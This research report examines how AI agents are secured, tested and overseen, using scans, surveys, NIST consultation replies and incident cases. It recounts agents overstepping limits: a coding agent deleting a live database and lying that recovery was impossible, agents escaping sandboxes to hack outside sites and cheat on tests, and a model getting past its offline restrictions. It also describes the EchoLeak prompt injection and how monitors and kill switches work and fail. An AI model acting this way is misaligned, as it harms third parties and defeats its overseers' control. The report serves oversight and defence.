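Researchers can examine some deployed systems without the developer's help. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support it. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that looks up orders, to the agents that connect to it. If the server is on the internet and does not require credentials, anyone can use its tools.

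*How are AI agents used?* (2026) collected about 177,000 tools for AI agents, mainly from public code repositories. The share that could change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a summary of the results in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026). Public code does not show how companies protect the tools they run, so other researchers contacted live servers.

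Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines that list devices on the internet to find 28,715 possible Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were real MCP servers. Of the 7,973 that gave a valid reply, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without credentials.

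That figure overstates the danger to businesses, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one server, which a company had meant for internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

Requiring credentials did not make a server safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used the OAuth access standard and found at least one flaw in every one. They could not complete the test on another 316 because of strict company access controls. The 119 were probably easier to attack than the servers left out.

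In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested how servers behaved rather than only checking the login. Over four scans in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities that warranted a report. Some were types that web developers have known for decades, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an ordinary request. This supports the security researchers who see familiar failures in agents. Padilla also points to newer weaknesses that ordinary security scanners do not look for, such as harmful instructions in a tool's description.

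Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, though a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key or password. In the larger scan by Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, and 29% of all servers used a fixed key. The two samples also differ, and Padilla's 640 servers are about 3% of the more than 21,000 that the internet-scanning company Censys had counted by May 2026.

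Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in the third scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. Many may have been short-lived experiments, which would fit what Zhou and colleagues found inside the open servers. Either way, a list of exposed servers goes out of date within days, so a company that checks its own servers once a year could easily miss an exposed one.

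Scans reach only servers open to the internet. A careful company would keep its agents' servers on an internal network, where outside researchers couldn't count them, so the scans overrepresent careless deployers and hobbyists. They also examine the tools, not the agents that use them.

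## What practitioners say in surveys and consultations

Outsiders can't scan agents that run on a company's internal network, so researchers also ask the people who build and secure them. These practitioners largely agree on what they need, but few of their answers show how well their controls work.

### How teams run the agents they have deployed

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and received 306 responses to an online survey between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 responses about agents already in use or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results come from far fewer answers.

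Of the 60 people who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 teams interviewed, engineers had fixed the order of the agent's work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks.

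The teams told interviewers that they accept less capable agents in return for more control. For example, one agent that investigates software failures has read-only access to the company's systems. It writes a bug report, and an engineer decides what to do.

People also do most of the checking. Among the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human reviewers, 52% used another AI model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and instead compared versions on live users or asked experts for feedback. Some teams that wanted test data spent months collecting and labelling it. The insurance team learns of some mistakes only when an approval is delayed or money is lost.

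When asked for their top priority, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The interviewed teams also put correct answers ahead of security, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. One team kept an old model running alongside its replacement because the new model broke parts of its agent. This supports the concern that test results may no longer hold after a change of model.

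### How far the survey's results apply

Pan and colleagues recruited people through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks, so the sample was not random. They also looked for agents that had reached users, so teams that gave up on an agent are mostly missing. Even with a random sample of 60 people, the true figure behind the 68% could be anywhere from about 56% to 79%. For the 74% who rely on human reviewers, the range would be about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues advise readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

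The survey is also getting old. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. By April 2026, Claude Code averaged about ten actions per user message. Coding agents are not typical of all agents, but a limit of ten steps may now be less common than it was.

The question about steps is ambiguous. The invoice agent makes three tool calls per invoice and handles about 100 invoices each working day. If nobody intervenes until the evening, one member of the finance team might answer "three steps" and another "300".

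### How the definition of an agent changes the result

Some researchers would not count a system as an agent if engineers had fixed its sequence of steps, and excluding such systems could reverse the survey's main finding. Suppose 80 of 100 surveyed systems follow a fixed sequence and 20 choose their own steps. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second stop for a person within ten steps, the overall figure is 68% (64 + 4 systems). Counting only the systems that choose their own steps would give 20%.

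Those two rates are invented, but the 80:20 split comes from Pan and colleagues' interviews. They also found that research prototypes took more steps than deployed agents. Their results are therefore good evidence about the narrow agents that companies trusted in 2025, but much weaker evidence about a general assistant.

NIST's consultation had a different scope. It asked only about agents that can make "persistent changes" outside themselves, as Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk, and excluded chatbots and document-search systems that do not act autonomously. The findings about "agents" from the survey and the consultation may therefore both be accurate but describe different systems.

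### Three industry figures

Reports on agent security often quote much more alarming numbers. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* repeats three of them from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group that shares its name with the certification standard for agents:

- 64% of companies with a turnover above $1 billion have lost more than $1 million to AI failures.
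- 80% of organisations have seen risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access to systems.
- 21% of executives have complete visibility into what their agents can access and do.

The first figure comes from a survey by EY, an accounting and consulting firm. It covers "AI failures" of every kind, so it does not isolate losses caused by agents. In *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, Sharma (2026) attributes losses to compliance failures and biased outputs, among other causes, and both of these can occur without an agent. Sharma is a managing partner at EY and argues in the same article that companies need stronger governance of agents, a service that consultants can sell. The $1 million threshold is also low for these companies, at most 0.1% of their annual turnover.

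Help Net Security does not name the surveys behind the other two figures, or give the sample size or question wording for any of the three. The 80% figure would be hard to interpret even with those details, because it counts organisations instead of failures. If a company runs 50 agents and each has a 3% chance of doing something risky in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, compared with 3% for a company with one equally safe agent. The figure may rise simply because companies use more agents.

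A company that logged nearly everything might still say it lacked "complete visibility". But if most companies do have large blind spots, the 80% figure could be too low, since executives can't report behaviour that nobody saw. Both figures support the claim that many companies have had trouble with agents and are unsure what their agents can access, but neither gives a failure rate that a finance director or an insurer could use.

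### What companies told NIST

The replies to NIST's consultation are more useful as expert testimony, because respondents could explain their reasoning. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies, from model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to banks and sellers of security software. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent, published a version of its reply as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, summarised its reply in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*.

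| Company | What it said the field needs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Terms for harm by an agent that nobody has compromised, ways to measure a system's security, realistic tests, and research on how people use agents |
| Google | Benchmarks designed for agents |
| Microsoft | A definition of "incident" that covers harm by an authorised agent, and additions to NIST's existing frameworks |
| Amazon | Extensions to existing frameworks, fixed controls outside the model, and evidence before each increase in autonomy |
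| Perplexity | Tests in which attackers adapt, rules for delegating access between agents, and guidance on groups of agents |

The most important gap for deployers is in measuring security. Anthropic told NIST that the field has security technology but lacks tools to assess how secure a particular system is. Realistic tests take custom engineering each time, so companies rarely run them and can't easily compare the results. Perplexity said that testing against a fixed set of attacks makes defences look better than they are.

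Perplexity also explained that scanning everything an agent reads is less useful when attacks are rare, because most alarms can be false. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an attack, and a scanner catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of 100,000 emails, it will flag 95 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so about nine in ten alarms will be false. A finance team that held every flagged email would mostly delay messages from genuine suppliers.

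Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity all recommended hard limits outside the model. The bank's €20,000 daily limit on the invoice agent is a simple example. Amazon calls its version a "security box", which every exchange between the agent and the outside world must pass through. All three companies also warned about approval fatigue, and Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers supports this warning. Amazon argued that reflexive approval shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail".

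This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of replies suggests, because several of the largest companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that sent its own reply and also argued for a layer outside the model. In that reply, *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the forum welcomed NIST's efforts to "establish more mature security practices", which suggests that the leading developers don't consider current practices fully mature.

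### How far fixed rules can go

The respondents disagreed more about how much fixed rules can do. BSA, a software trade group, said that agents switch between tools in ways that make "static policy enforcement" difficult, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Perplexity wants at least one layer of fixed rules but concedes that nobody can yet list every legitimate sequence of actions for an agent that takes open-ended requests. AWS expects that specialised AI agents might eventually replace some fixed rules. That could make the limits more flexible, but it would also bring back the reliance on a model's judgement that fixed rules were meant to avoid.

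Perplexity was unusual in rating how mature each kind of defence is. It rated lists of permitted tools and human confirmation as the most mature, because companies already use them widely, and said that neither scanning inputs nor training the model gives reliable protection alone. But it also warned about approval fatigue, so a control that is mature in the sense of being widely used can evidently still fail often. Lists of permitted tools and human confirmation also deserve separate ratings, since fatigue affects only the people who confirm.

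### Replies that favour the company's own products

Many respondents recommended something they sell. After presenting its four principles, AWS describes Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a product that implements them. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, warned of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

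Anthropic asked NIST to support open standards from industry-led bodies and presented its own Model Context Protocol as the example to follow in producing them. It also opposed detailed technical mandates and criticised intermediaries that might block agents from websites or charge them for access. Anthropic would benefit from both positions because its own agents browse the web.

A recommendation can be sound even if the company making it stands to profit. Amazon's case for limits outside the model is more convincing than its case for AgentCore, because researchers with no product to sell have also called for such limits. Admissions that could discourage customers also deserve more weight. Anthropic said that the tools connecting to agents have no shared baseline for "secure enough", though it created the protocol many of them use. Perplexity's doubts about scanning and training apply to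 its own browser agent.

Wallsten and Oh Lam think no company is currently powerful enough to dictate the whole framework, but they see a risk in NIST choosing one design, especially for agents' identities. Other firms would then have to build around it. Courts, government buyers and insurers might also treat a voluntary NIST standard as the test of reasonable care, making it hard for companies to ignore.

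### Comparing the answers with other evidence

Riggs and colleagues report that respondents to NIST widely agreed that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents. The teams that Pan and colleagues studied were more worried about reliability. Much of this difference probably arose because NIST asked specifically about security and drew responses from many firms that sell it.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) addressed reliability even though the consultation was about security. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, it argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.999%, the invoice agent would make one mistake about every four years. To demonstrate that level, a team would need roughly 300,000 invoices in a row without a mistake, which would take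 more than 12 years. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark.

Anthropic's labelled usage data show safeguards and human involvement in most of its customers' tool calls, which broadly confirms the habits practitioners describe. Public documents are less complete. At least three of the 20 interviewed teams described testing agents' work in a sandbox, whereas the AI Agent Index found public information on sandboxing for only nine of 30 agents. The two groups of agents differ, but the interviews suggest that some companies take precautions they don't publish. Companies can also recommend precautions that their public documents don't show them taking. Perplexity told NIST that running agents in sandboxes is the first step in protecting the system around the model, a month after the index had found no public evidence of sandboxing for its Comet browser.

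None of these sources can establish that the safeguards prevent harm. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads an AI research lab at Stanford and contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates between companies with specific technical controls and companies with only general governance. Koyejo also co-founded a company that sells AI security, so this admission goes against his commercial interest.

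Practitioners can't fill that gap from memory, because they know only about failures that someone noticed. A finance team that never checks its agent's payments against suppliers' confirmed accounts could truthfully say in a survey that it knows of no forged invoice the agent has paid.

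## Incidents, near-misses and how organisations respond

When someone notices that an agent has done something wrong, the organisation has to work out what kind of incident it is. The security team can change a password that a thief has stolen, but this doesn't help if the agent used its own password to do something nobody asked for, because the team would have to give the new password to the same agent.

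### What counts as a control incident

In their October practices for incident response, NIST, NSA and CISA supplied the terms Anthropic had asked for to describe harm by an agent that nobody has compromised. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits. These limits can be explicit, such as a rule against editing a ledger, or implied by the task. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

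The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. If an agent obeys instructions that a forger hid in an invoice, the agencies count its action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary security breach targets a computer system or its data. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. But a control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include moving machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments without authorisation.

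The definitions would sort the invoice agent's failures roughly as follows.

| What the agent does | Category |
|---|---|
| Changes due dates in the ledger to reduce the number of overdue invoices | Control incident |
| Tries to change the dates, but its permissions prevent it | Near-miss |
| Pays a forger because of hidden text in an email | Security breach |
| Pays a friend's firm because a dishonest clerk told it to | Misuse |
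| Reads €1,450 as €14,500 and pays the larger sum | Malfunction, and perhaps also a control incident if the payment broke a limit |

The last row is debatable, and so is the word "significant", which has no threshold. A finance team may also be unable to tell a control incident from a security breach until it has checked the agent's logs for the hidden text. In either case, the team should therefore start by stopping the agent and saving the evidence.

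### Five stages and ten practices

The agencies divide the work into five stages with ten voluntary practices. The practices may apply to deployers of highly capable agents as well as to the organisations that train and test them.

| Stage | Practices | What a finance team could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff ready to respond. | Limit the agent's payments and rehearse the response to a wrongful one |
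| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Compare payments with the bank statement, and plant an error to see whether the comparison catches it |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down the activity. | Copy the logs and suspend payments |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Try to repeat the failure under the new limits |
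| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. | Tell the unpaid supplier, the authorities if necessary, and other users of the same agent |

Much of the preparation is ordinary security work, such as least privilege, a short list of permitted websites, and drills, but some is specific to agents. The agencies tell organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. Under older guidance, organisations would expect this only of an intruder. The agencies recommend discarding each computing environment after one use, and restricting any channel through which agents could coordinate without permission or copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Organisations should also decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and automate those responses.

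The agencies want people as well as AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson (2026) reports this testimony in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, and adds that the guidance recommends independent outside auditors and more executive involvement in decisions to pause or restart a project. Critics have argued that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known research groups, including METR, when they could hire established incident response firms.

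### Missing severity scores

The agencies ask each organisation to score the severity of its incidents and near-misses, and say that some practices may apply only above a certain severity. But they leave defining the scores to future work. One company might rate a sandbox escape as severe because the barrier failed, while another rates it as minor because nobody was hurt. Their reports could not then be compared.

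MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies reported incidents by severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and by ten types of harm, including financial loss and physical harm. Such a scale works for events that caused harm, but it would give the lowest score to most near-misses, even those that expose the same weakness as a disaster.

The agencies also postpone the question of how to use AI systems to test the controls on critical systems by attacking them, since a test that went too far could do real damage. A NIST workshop in May, with more than 400 participants, identified other gaps. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work on collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibility among model developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. Nelson's *800-61 and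 potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), presented at the workshop, points out that the guide is for cyber security incidents. In such incidents, an AI system can be the target or a tool that helps an attacker deceive people.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting publicly about it. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, which was false.

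The lasting harm was small because Lemkin recovered the data. The system lacked a barrier between the agent and the live database, which only a written instruction protected. The event was a control incident under the agencies' later definition. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it touch their code.

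### A flaw in an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's emails and files. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security described a flaw they had found in it, which they named EchoLeak. An attacker could send a user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an unrelated question, it could send confidential data to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

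Microsoft had a filter for such instructions and restricted outgoing links, but the researchers found ways past both. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the researchers published their findings, and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak could have caused serious harm, but it was neither a control incident nor a near-miss in the agencies' sense, because any leak would have resulted from an attacker's instructions. A company that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss one of the main dangers to its invoice agent.

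### Three actions that a classifier stopped

Anthropic has described three actions by Claude that auto mode's classifier stopped inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of the chips that were running training jobs.
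- When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

None of the three cases caused harm, and Claude then found a safer method or consulted the user. Anthropic does not mention an attacker in any of them. Claude was trying to finish its task, and each time it chose an action far broader than the task required. These near-misses are useful because they show where the agent's permissions were too wide. For example, an agent that only needs to set up billing access should not be able to hand out full control of an account.

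Anthropic has also given the classifier new rules for sharing data, and it now checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before code leaves the user's computer. However, Anthropic chose the three examples to promote auto mode and gave no examples of harmful actions that the classifier had let through.

### Agents that broke into other companies

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a group of its agents had escaped from a sandbox during a cyber security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Outside researchers later found that in May OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. These details come from *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude hacked outside systems during security exercises,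 and Google and Meta had similar incidents.

The victims had no part in the tests. Security experts told Johnson's news site, CyberScoop, that the companies' test environments had lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the think tank CSIS, also found deep flaws in the developers' security practices and in AI regulation. OpenAI responded by rebuilding much of its research infrastructure.

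### What the victims can expect

In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and the preparation stage includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but the company whose agent caused the damage decides whether to follow either recommendation. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki and RubyGems incidents until the outside researchers had uncovered them.

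The victim of an incident also needs its own response plan. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they would know whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers if a supplier's internal test breached their systems. Most of the October practices would not help, because they concern the agent's operator, and the victim cannot read the agent's logs or switch it off.

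It is also unclear whether a victim could recover its losses. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that there are essential gaps in legal liability for agents' actions, especially for model developers. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, so that incident will not clarify the law.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It made a longer list of changes after a second event on 20 September, when a research model in training got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, when it had finished its investigation and strengthened its defences.

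During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

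OpenAI set out its wider approach in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the containment works. Virtual machines separate the workloads. To find weaknesses first, OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet, escape from their sandboxes or contact other isolated agents. OpenAI also monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

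A central system called Control Room can block a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The infrastructure that runs the models enforces the order, so stopping a model does not depend on each research team having built its own off switch. If Control Room fails during frontier research, the models' output stops too. When monitoring finds that a model has broken out or reached the internet, the system automatically pauses the run and alerts the security team.

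Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person, but an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more in that time, and 1,000 copies could make 7,000. The thirty-five seconds also start only when someone or something gives the order, so the total delay depends on how quickly the monitors notice the problem. Blocking a model's output may not stop a program that the agent has already started. The limit would contain a slow search for weaknesses much better than a single irreversible action.

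These measures match several of the October practices, particularly the one on verifying containment before a restart. Nearly everything known about the measures comes from OpenAI, which concedes that a more capable model might still get past them.

### Why cases do not give a rate

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and it can also show which control was missing. But estimating how often the failure happens requires the number of failures and the number of times agents ran, and neither figure is public.

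Companies have little legal duty to report incidents. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer's duty to report covers only "critical safety incidents". An event qualifies if it kills or injures more than 50 people, does $1 billion worth of damage, or involves deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the attacks on Hugging Face, the wiki or RubyGems. Johnson reported that researchers at the frontier developers have said hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

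Suppose the public knows of ten escapes, the true number is between ten and 1,000, and the developers ran between one million and 100 million tests in which an escape was possible. The escape rate per test could then be as low as one in 10 million or as high as one in 1,000. An insurer could not price a policy from a range that wide.

Trends in reported accidents are just as hard to interpret. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so reported accidents could have risen fivefold over those months without any increase in the risk per user. Reports can also increase because monitoring improves or one scandal prompts other companies to check their records.

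Even with a known denominator, the rate at which a classifier blocks actions does not by itself show that it prevented any accidents, because the blocks may be false alarms. At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier in Claude Code blocked something in about 10% of sessions, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call for an earlier version. At that rate, a session of 26 calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

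Incident databases have a similar limitation because they mostly contain events that reached the news, but organisations can still learn from them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that tracking incidents reveals new risks as they emerge and helps organisations adapt faster. A finance team could use a database to write test cases for its invoice agent, as long as it did not use the number of entries to estimate how likely an incident is.

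### How aviation and software security collect reports

American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence since 1976. NASA runs the system, and it cannot punish the people who report because it does not regulate airlines. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime.

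NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, but NASA warns users not to infer from them how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Aviation's accident rates come from accidents that operators must report and government investigators examine, and from the authorities' rough figures for flights and flying hours. AI agents have no equivalent of either the voluntary system or the one for measuring accident rates. If aviation used the American states' reporting threshold for AI, operators would not have to report most fatal crashes of small aircraft.

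*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes an AI incident system modelled on those in American civil aviation, nuclear power and sensitive biological research. The system is meant to counter threats to national security. That aim suits break-ins by frontier models, but few failures of an agent that handles invoices would threaten national security.

Software security has a public register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which has numbered each listed flaw since 1999. Researchers usually tell the company first and publish once a fix is ready. EchoLeak went through this process and received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The register works well for a flaw in a particular product that someone can fix. It suits the deletion of Lemkin's database less well, because an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions can't be fixed by correcting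 a line of code and may change with the next model. The register also counts flaws rather than attacks, so a single entry may correspond to no attacks or to thousands.

### Were the incidents preventable?

The Singapore group says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who similarly think that long-standing security measures can largely control the risks of hacking by AI. The cases here mostly support both views.

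| Case | Older method that could have prevented it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Separate live and development databases | Almost none |
| EchoLeak | Keep outsiders' emails apart from confidential files | The assistant would be much less useful |
| Anthropic's three near-misses | Narrower permissions | Some engineering work needs broad access |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Stricter network limits and outside monitoring | The agents were skilled at finding gaps |
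| OpenAI's September incident | Complete isolation from the internet | OpenAI had already tightened its isolation after July |

Replit's case is the clearest, because programmers have kept test data apart from live data for decades. EchoLeak is harder, because customers buy Copilot to search both outsiders' emails and confidential files. Microsoft could have prevented the leak by never letting Copilot read the two together. But nobody has a filter that reliably recognises hidden instructions, so the existing method of separating them works only by removing part of the product's function.

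OpenAI's September incident is the strongest evidence against the group's view. Keeping a computer off the internet is an old precaution, and OpenAI had a large budget and, after a recent scandal, a strong reason to get it right, but its model still got through. People can nearly always name a measure in hindsight that would have worked, but an organisation has to find every gap beforehand, because a capable agent needs only one. The monitoring did work, though, which suggests old methods can limit such an incident even when they fail to prevent it.

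Five cases cannot show what share of all incidents was preventable. Failures with a simple explanation are probably also more likely to become public, which would make the known cases look more preventable than the rest.

The group adds that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use the ones they have. Replit could have separated its customers' databases at any time, but it announced the change only after a customer publicly described losing his data.

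## What a mature practice would need

A finance team can already carry out most of an assurance plan for its invoice agent, but would have to guess at some steps. The plan below aims to meet the five marks of a mature practice, from stating a tolerable risk to learning from failures. All its figures are illustrative.

### The tolerable loss

The finance director decides that the company can bear an average of €1,000 a month in wrongful payments, and no more than €20,000 on any one day. The monthly figure might come from what the clerks' mistakes used to cost. The director also requires that the agent hold up no more than 1 in 200 genuine invoices, because an agent that paid nobody would meet both payment limits.

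Today's tools fully support this step, which needs only the company's accounts and a decision.

### Hazards and controls

The team then lists the ways the agent could do harm and assigns a control to each.

| Hazard | Main control | Do today's tools support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a forger | The bank pays only accounts that a colleague has confirmed by telephone | Yes, though a forger may deceive the colleague |
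| Pays the wrong amount, or pays twice | Ordinary code compares the amount with the ledger, and the bank refuses a repeated reference | Yes |
| Hides overdue invoices by changing their due dates | The agent can mark an invoice as paid but cannot edit dates | Yes |
| Leaves a genuine supplier unpaid | A program lists every invoice still unpaid after ten days | Yes |
| Sends suppliers' data to an outsider | A sandbox blocks unlisted sites, and emails go only to addresses on file | Partly, because a permitted email can still contain the wrong data |
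| Agrees to new terms with a supplier's agent | A clerk approves any change of terms | Partly, because the team cannot test the two agents together |

The team must also decide which other actions a person must approve. In *AURA*, Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025) propose having a language model score each action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk, then combining the scores into a weighted average out of 100. Under their sample thresholds, the agent goes ahead if the average is below 30, and a person decides if it is above 60.

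An average can hide a high risk on one dimension. Suppose a payment to an unconfirmed account scores 1 for financial loss and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, such as fairness and privacy. With equal weights, the average is 100 × 1.4 / 5 = 28, which is low enough that the agent pays. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions, which could flag this payment for review. But a firm rule against paying unconfirmed accounts is simpler and does not depend on a model's scores.

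### How many tests

The director allots €500, half of the monthly tolerance, to forgeries and keeps the rest for other causes. Two forgeries of €8,000 arrive each month, so the company can afford to pay 1 in 32 of them. The team has to see 95 test forgeries refused in a row, by the formula for failure-free trials. If one gets through, the team needs about 150 in all. The target for delays requires 598 genuine invoices in a row with none wrongly held up. These should come from as many suppliers as possible, since invoices from the same supplier look alike.

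The forgeries should go through the whole process, including the colleague who confirms accounts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend such tests of reviewers in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. If the team spread 95 forgeries over three months, though, the colleague would see more than one every working day instead of two a month. That would probably make the colleague more suspicious than usual, so the test may overstate how well the process catches forgeries.

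Today's tools can run these tests and count the results, but they cannot show that the test forgeries resemble the ones criminals will send next year.

### A payment limit that widens

At first, the agent only proposes payments and a clerk makes them. Then the agent pays small invoices on its own, up to a limit that rises as it makes more payments without errors.

Suppose the agent handles *m* payments a month and has gone *t* months without a wrongful one. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is below about 3/(*mt*). If every failure cost the full ceiling of *L* euros, the average monthly loss would be below

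*m* × *L* × 3/(*mt*) = 3*L*/*t*

The number of payments cancels out. To keep the loss under €1,000 a month, the team needs a clean record of 3*L*/1,000 months.

| Ceiling for payments without a clerk | Clean record needed first |
|---|---|
| €250 | About three weeks |
| €1,000 | 3 months |
| €5,000 | 15 months |

The bank's daily limit of €20,000 applies throughout. The calculation assumes that larger payments are no more likely to go wrong than smaller ones, but a forger who learns of the ceiling will ask for slightly less than that. A wrongful payment may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains, so a payment should count towards the record only after, say, 60 days.

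The team must also be able to lower the ceiling immediately. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent, authorised to spend $20,000, that negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Its owner realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. To avoid this, the bank should look up the current ceiling before every payment. Existing tools can do that and can keep the record on which the ceiling depends.

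### Retesting, independent checks and retirement

The team retests the agent whenever someone changes its model, instructions, tools or permissions. It also retests after any wrongful payment, or when the share of invoices the agent holds up moves well outside its usual range. Today's tools can rerun the tests, but the team can't use them to determine how much of the old record still counts. After a change of model, a cautious team would return the ceiling to €250 and start again. If the developer replaced the model every six months, the agent would never reach the €5,000 ceiling.

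An internal auditor, or an outside tester not paid by the seller, would write the forgeries used to test the agent and keep them from the agent's developer. Such a tester can already examine the company's set-up, but usually can't see the model developer's internal tests or unpublished failures.

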